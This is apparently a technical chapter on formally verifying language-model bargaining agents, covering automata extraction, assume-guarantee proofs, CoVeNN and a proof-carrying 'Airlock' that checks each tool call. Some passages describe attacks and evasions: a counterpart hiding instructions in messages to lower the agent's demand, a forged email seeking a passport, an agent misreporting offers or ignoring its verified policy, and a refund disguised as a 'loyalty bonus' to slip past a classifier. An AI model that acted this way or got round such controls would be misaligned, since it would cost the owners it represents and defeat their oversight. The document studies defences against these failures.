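The two kinds of error affect a bargaining agent differently. If "I offer 46" falls in a box for low offers, the agent refuses a deal it could have taken. If "You get 55% of the 80 left after costs" falls outside every box, the proof doesn't cover it, and the agent may settle for 44. Both errors seem likely because Sentence-BERT places similar sentences close together. "I offer 46" differs from "I offer 44" by one digit, while the percentage offer shares hardly any words with either.

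Proving that every low offer lands in a verified box would mean verifying Sentence-BERT, itself a transformer, over every possible text.

### Grammars and automata

The other approach is to limit what the counterpart can send. Suppose the platform delivers only messages of the form "OFFER n", where n is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the agent sees only the latest offer and the round number. Over 20 rounds there are 45 × 20 = 900 possible prompts with an offer below 45. The owner can run the model on all of them and check every reply. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token and runs in a fixed software environment, these checks are a complete proof and require no verifier.

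The proof depends on leaving earlier offers out of the model's input. If the input includes all 20 offers, there are 101²⁰, or about 10⁴⁰, possible histories, too many to check one by one. But a language model given only two numbers has little advantage over a small ReLU policy.

A richer grammar that permits infinitely many messages can still be manageable if a *finite automaton* can check whether a message follows it. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one symbol at a time. For example, an automaton that recognises two-digit numbers below 45 only has to store whether the first digit was 0–3, 4 or 5–9. If another automaton imitated the agent, a program could run the two side by side and search for a combination of states where the offer is low and the agent accepts. With 10 states in one and 1,000 in the other, the program would search at most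 10,000 combinations to cover messages of every length.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposes a way to get such an automaton from a transformer with one layer. In a *weighted* automaton, each step carries a number, and the numbers together give the probability or score of a text. The method has two stages:

1. Rewrite attention as a recurrent network. Attention computes a weighted average, so the network can keep running totals for the top and bottom of the fraction. These totals depend on the last token's query, so each possible last token needs its own version.
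2. Make a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every ending, up to some maximum length, and fill in the network's output for each combination. If every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows, an automaton with r states reproduces the table exactly. Otherwise the method finds an approximation and bounds its error.

The obstacle is the size of the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each require about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. With a grammar of 12 symbols, beginnings and endings of up to four symbols each require only about 500 million. The paper reports no experiments on real transformers and attributes this to the exponential growth in computation.

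It also describes a statistical test that uses only samples to check whether a model's outputs are close to those of a given automaton. Passing this test would be weak support for a threshold promise. If the probabilities that the model and the automaton assign to each text differ by a total of 0.01 across all texts, the automaton may never cross the threshold while the model crosses it 0.5% of the time.

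A faster extraction method would not always help, because the automaton can be enormous. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that, for some transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n, the smallest equivalent automaton has at least about 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. For n = 10, that is roughly 10³⁰⁸. Their proof uses hardmax attention and transformers that implement huge counters, and ordinary training may never produce such transformers.

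In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) avoid extraction by learning a readable program directly from examples. The program is written in C-RASP, a small language based on counting symbols that researchers use as a formal model of what transformers can learn. An existing program checker, Kind2, then compares the learned program with a specification over texts of every length. If the two disagree, Kind2 returns a text on which they differ, and the search for a better program continues.

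In one experiment, the method searched for a smaller program equivalent to a given one. It succeeded within 300 seconds for 15 of 18 simple formal languages, and checking took 10 to 91 seconds in total for each. The languages involve tasks such as matching brackets or deciding which of two letters is more common, which are much simpler than recognising an offer in English. Checking C-RASP programs is also undecidable in general, so Kind2 may never finish on some of them.

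These proofs apply only to the learned program, not to the weights of any transformer. An owner could still use such a program as a filter that forwards only messages that match the platform's grammar. The language model behind the filter would remain unverified, except on messages the owner can check individually.

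## Agents that use tools

A language model that negotiates for a firm rarely works alone. A surrounding program, the *harness*, writes the model's input, runs the tools that the model asks for, and turns its reply into an offer that binds the owner. The agent's policy is this whole arrangement, and the network computes only one step of it. Several other parts can change the agent's offers while the weights stay the same:

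- the system prompt, which contains the owner's standing instructions
- documents that the agent retrieves, such as price lists and web pages
- results from calculators, converters and code
- notes that the agent saved in earlier rounds or earlier deals
- the code that reads an amount out of the model's reply and signs it.

### One deal, step by step

Suppose the surplus is €100,000, the threshold is €45,000 and the counterpart offers $50,000.

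1. The harness puts the system prompt, the saved notes and the new message into the model's input.
2. The model asks a currency tool to convert $50,000.
3. The tool applies a stored rate of 0.92 and returns €46,000.
4. The model replies that it accepts.
5. The harness reads the reply and signs an acceptance of $50,000.
6. A payment service transfers the money, and the harness saves a note about the deal.

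The network satisfied the verified property because its input listed the offer's value as €46,000. But if today's exchange rate is 0.88, the offer is worth €44,000 and the agent has crossed its threshold. The table lists two other ways this can happen.

| Source of the crossing | Network's output on the platform | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Currency conversion | accepts an offer valued at €46,000 | €44,000 at today's rate |
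| Later fee | accepts €46,000 | €44,620 after a 3% payment fee |
| Second channel | demands €46,000 | €41,000 after a €5,000 refund that the agent offered by email |

Saved notes can cause the same damage more slowly. Suppose the harness shortens its notes after each round and drops the words "less the usual €2,000" from its record of an offer. Several rounds later, the model accepts an offer recorded as €46,000 that is actually worth €44,000. Notes serve the same purpose as a recurrent network's hidden state, but they are text of no fixed length, and outsiders can influence them. A message the agent saves today becomes part of its input next week, and a counterpart can also publish a web page that the agent is likely to retrieve.

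### What a proof of the whole agent needs

A full proof has three parts: a model of each tool that includes everything the tool might return, a property of the network that holds for all those returned values, and a proof that the two together imply the policy never crosses the threshold.

For the currency example, write v for the true value of the offer and m for the converter's figure. Suppose that

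- the converter never overstates the value by more than 2%, so m ≤ 1.02v
- the payment service takes at most 3%, so the owner receives at least 0.97v
- the network accepts only if m ≥ 47,500.

The owner then receives at least 0.97 × 47,500/1.02, or about €45,170, so the promise holds. If the network accepted any m of 45,000 or more, the guarantee would be only about €42,790. The owner therefore has to verify the network against an internal threshold of at least about €47,320 to announce €45,000.

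The stored rate in the example overstates the offer by about 4.5%, which breaks the first assumption. The proof would still be correct, but it wouldn't apply to that deal. None of the three inequalities covers email, so a proof of the whole agent also needs a complete list of the ways the agent can commit its owner or spend money.

Tools that return text are much harder to model than a converter. A web search can return almost anything, so the only safe model of its output is "any text", and the verifier must then prove that the network never crosses the threshold for any possible text. The harness can avoid this by passing on only a number within a fixed range. The same method works for memory. If the notes consist of the last offer and the round number, and a simple program updates them, the verifier can treat them as two more numerical inputs.

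### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists have split proofs in this way for decades, under the name *assume-guarantee reasoning*. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) writes each piece as a triple ⟨A, M, P⟩, which means that component M has property P as long as its surroundings satisfy assumption A. Two pieces that run in sequence combine as follows:

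if ⟨A, M₁, I⟩ and ⟨I, M₂, G⟩ hold, then ⟨A, M₁ followed by M₂, G⟩ holds.

M₁ guarantees the condition I, and M₂ assumes it. Here M₁ is the converter, M₂ is the network, and I is m ≤ 1.02v. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) calls finding suitable conditions the main challenge. A bound as loose as m ≤ 1.5v would force the network to turn down most good offers to be safe, while no real converter could satisfy m = v.

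Most of this work is about vehicles and other physical systems. The 2023 paper separates the controller and the physics, which ordinary model checkers can handle, from the sensor and the vision network, which are hard to analyse precisely. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a specification for the network from the property the whole system should have. A neural network verifier checks that the network meets this specification, and a theorem prover establishes that meeting it guarantees the system-level property. The specifications are written in Vehicle, a language that compiles each one into a training objective, queries for Marabou and Agda code. For the bargaining agent, the network's specification would be "accept only if m ≥ 47,500", and the theorem prover would handle the calculation with 1.02 and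 0.97.

Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule inside a single network in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. Large networks often defeat verifiers because the calculation doesn't fit in a graphics processor's memory. Their tool, CoVeNN, cuts the network into consecutive pieces and checks one at a time:

1. Compute guaranteed ranges for the values that each piece passes to the next.
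2. Check whether the last range proves the property. If it does, stop.
3. Otherwise, run a search for the extreme values that actually occur, and guess a range between these and the guaranteed ones.
4. Ask an ordinary verifier to prove the guess. If it can't, loosen the guess by exactly the amount that the verifier's own bound requires.
5. Use the tighter ranges as the input set for the next piece, and try the property again.

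Suppose a value is guaranteed to lie between −5 and 5, and the search finds only values from −2 to 2. CoVeNN might try the range −3.5 to 3.5. If the verifier can prove only that the value stays above −4, the lower limit becomes −4, which is tighter than −5. A bad guess wastes time but never makes the proof unsound.

In the submitted version of the paper, Duong and colleagues tested 20 properties on each of seven networks, using a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Four networks classify images (ResNet) and three compress and reconstruct them (VAE). The last two columns show how many properties NeuralSAT proved as part of CoVeNN and by itself.

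| Network | Layers | Neurons | Parameters | In pieces | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, basic | 20 | 43,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 3 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 39,000 | 19 | 0 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 15,000 | 5 | 0 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 283,000 | 113,000 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 627,000 | 230,000 | 9 | 0 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 700,000 | 348,000 | 18 | 0 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 706,000 | 13 | 0 |

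With NeuralSAT as the underlying verifier, splitting the network into pieces proved 95 of 140 cases, while verifying it whole proved 14. With α,β-CROWN, the totals were 59 split and 11 whole. Splitting without the tightening steps proved 45 cases with NeuralSAT, so tightening accounts for about half of that verifier's successes on split networks. The largest network needed only three pieces.

This is good evidence that splitting saves memory, but it doesn't show that CoVeNN could verify a bargaining agent. All 140 properties are local, each covering small changes to one image. The smallest GPT-2 has about 175 times as many parameters as ResNet36, and attention is harder to bound than the layers in these networks. CoVeNN also can't disprove a promise, because it returns "unknown" whenever it fails to find a proof. Every piece is part of one network, so the method doesn't cover converters,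 fees or email.

### Handing the decision to a small policy

An owner can shrink the verification problem by not letting the language model choose the demand. Instead, the model reads the messages and outputs two numbers, the counterpart's toughness and the fraction of time left. The harness clamps both to the range from 0 to 1, and the small bargaining network from the earlier sections computes the demand from them.

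The proof for that network covers every pair of inputs, so the demand never falls below 0.50, whatever values the language model outputs. This holds even if the counterpart hides instructions to the model in a message, an attack known as *prompt injection*. The attack can still cost the owner money, because the demand drops from 0.70 to 0.50 if the model outputs full toughness and no time left.

Accepting offers needs more care because a language model that passes the offer to the policy can misreport it, as a dishonest owner could. The platform should therefore send offers directly to the small policy as numbers.

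The small policy could also be a short program. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose writing policies as source code instead of weights, so that agents can read and respond to each other's policies. A language model writes the code and revises it using the results of trial games and software tests. They report that this works on several simple coordination games and a task where agents gather food on a grid.

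The readers in this scheme are also language models, which Lin and colleagues call "approximate interpreters". The models' judgement of a program is not a proof, and Lin and colleagues note that verifying arbitrary programs is undecidable. But a bargaining policy can be simple enough to check. If its last line before signing is "if the offer is below 45, reject", a person can check it in a minute.

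The proof doesn't bind the agent to use the small policy. A language model that can sign offers itself can ignore the policy, and so can the owner. This is Leskelä's point that delegation has to be credible. Control of the signature could bind them both. The marketplace would recognise only one signing key for the agent, held inside a program that signs only the small policy's output. Attestation, or a zero-knowledge proof of which weights ran, could show the counterpart that this program is in place. The agent would also have to lose its other ways of making concessions, such as sending refunds or promising discounts by email.

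### A proof for every action

The other approach leaves the decision with the language model and checks its actions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system where an agent must submit a mathematical proof with every tool call. The idea comes from *proof-carrying code*, a 1990s technique in which a program arrives with a proof of its own safety.

The parties first write a contract in a formal language. It states which conditions must hold at all times, which tools the agent may use and what each tool might do. The agent runs inside the *Airlock*, an isolated environment that controls access to those tools. For each call, the Airlock works out the statement that needs proving:

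in every state that fits what the agent can see and satisfies the contract, every outcome that the tool's model allows also satisfies the contract.

The agent, or any theorem prover it uses, has to find a proof. The Airlock only checks the proof, which is much easier, and runs the call if the proof is correct. The tool's model must also allow at least one outcome. Otherwise the tool would pass every check, just as any promise is provable when the input set is empty.

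Suppose the contract requires that the owner receive at least €45,000 from any deal, and the tool's model allows exchange rates from 0.88 to 0.92 euros per dollar and fees of up to 3%. Accepting $50,000 could yield as little as €42,680, so the agent can't prove that the deal meets the minimum. Accepting $53,000 yields at least €45,240, which the agent can prove with a few lines of arithmetic. If the rate can change while the agent looks for a proof, the proof has to cover those changes too.

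Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The contract sets a budget of €2,000, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 and lets the agent send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and later tries to send the passport in response to a forged email. The Airlock blocks both tool calls because the agent can't prove that either one respects the contract. It does this without detecting the commission or the forgery.

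The theorems guarantee the following for every agent, including a malicious one, under assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The contract's conditions hold at every moment from its start until it closes, including while a tool is running.
- If the contract pays out on completion, the agreed goal had been met when the payment began.
- If the contract has a deadline, the procedure that settles or terminates it starts by then.

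The agent isn't guaranteed to get anything done. If it never finds a proof, it never acts, and the counterpart gets no deal. Ciliberto and colleagues provide machine-checked proofs in Lean, a theorem prover, but leave practical evaluation to future work, including whether agents can find proofs quickly enough and with reasonable resources.

For a single price threshold, this machinery may be more than the owner needs. A fixed rule that computes each deal's worst-case value and blocks anything below €45,000 would enforce the same limit without proofs from the agent. Proofs become more useful when a safe action depends on hidden information or on several services at once, and no simple rule covers every case.

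### What the Airlock has to assume

The guarantee depends on a sound proof checker, an Airlock that runs as designed, and a contract that accurately states the parties' intentions. It also depends on assumptions about the tools and the agent's isolation. These assumptions closely match the three crossings in the currency example.

| Source of the crossing | What has to be true to prevent it |
|---|---|
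| Currency conversion | The contract treats a stored rate as a past report, and the tool's model covers how far the rate may since have moved |
| Later fee | The tool's model includes every fee, and the payment service keeps to its stated maximum |
| Second channel | The agent can act only through the Airlock |

The assumption about tools is demanding because a model has to cover every state that can occur during a call, including changes that the agent doesn't cause and calls that never finish. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reusable modules, so that one careful analysis of a payment service can support many contracts. They also want each remaining assumption to have a named party who answers for it. For example, a payment company might guarantee its maximum fee. Such a guarantee helps the owner recover a loss, but it doesn't prevent the policy from crossing the threshold.

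Isolation restricts the agent but not its owner, who could still call the counterpart and settle for €40,000. The paper's remedy for outside interference is *custody*, in which the Airlock itself holds the protected resource. For a bargaining promise, the Airlock would have to hold the only key that can sign a deal. The contract should also run for a fixed period or give the counterpart a veto over changes, since otherwise the owner can replace it with a weaker one.

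Email is still hard to verify inside the Airlock, because it is hard to write a formal condition for whether a message offers a concession. The parties can appoint an *expert*, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its classification as final. The theorem then guarantees that the agent sends no message that the expert classed as a concession. The expert may still fail to recognize a concession if a counterpart gets the agent to word a refund as a "loyalty bonus".

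### What this leaves unproved about the weights

Ciliberto and colleagues write that their system "never looks inside the agent", and they list "a verification of the model" among the common misreadings of their work. The theorems are about actions that pass through the Airlock. They would also hold for a network that tries to accept €25,000 in every round, so the counterpart could not learn from them which kind of network it faces.

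The counterpart may not mind, because a blocked acceptance protects the threshold as well as a refusal does. But the difference matters for promises to act. An owner can prove that a small policy accepts any offer of at least 47 in the last round, and the signing program will then sign that acceptance. The Airlock can stop the agent from accepting 44, but it doesn't make the agent accept 47 unless the parties write that acceptance into the Airlock's control routine.

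The difference also matters once the contract ends. A proof about weights holds wherever those weights run, as long as the arithmetic and the input set are the same. If the owner copies the language model to an ordinary server, the Airlock's guarantee no longer applies, and the model may accept €25,000.
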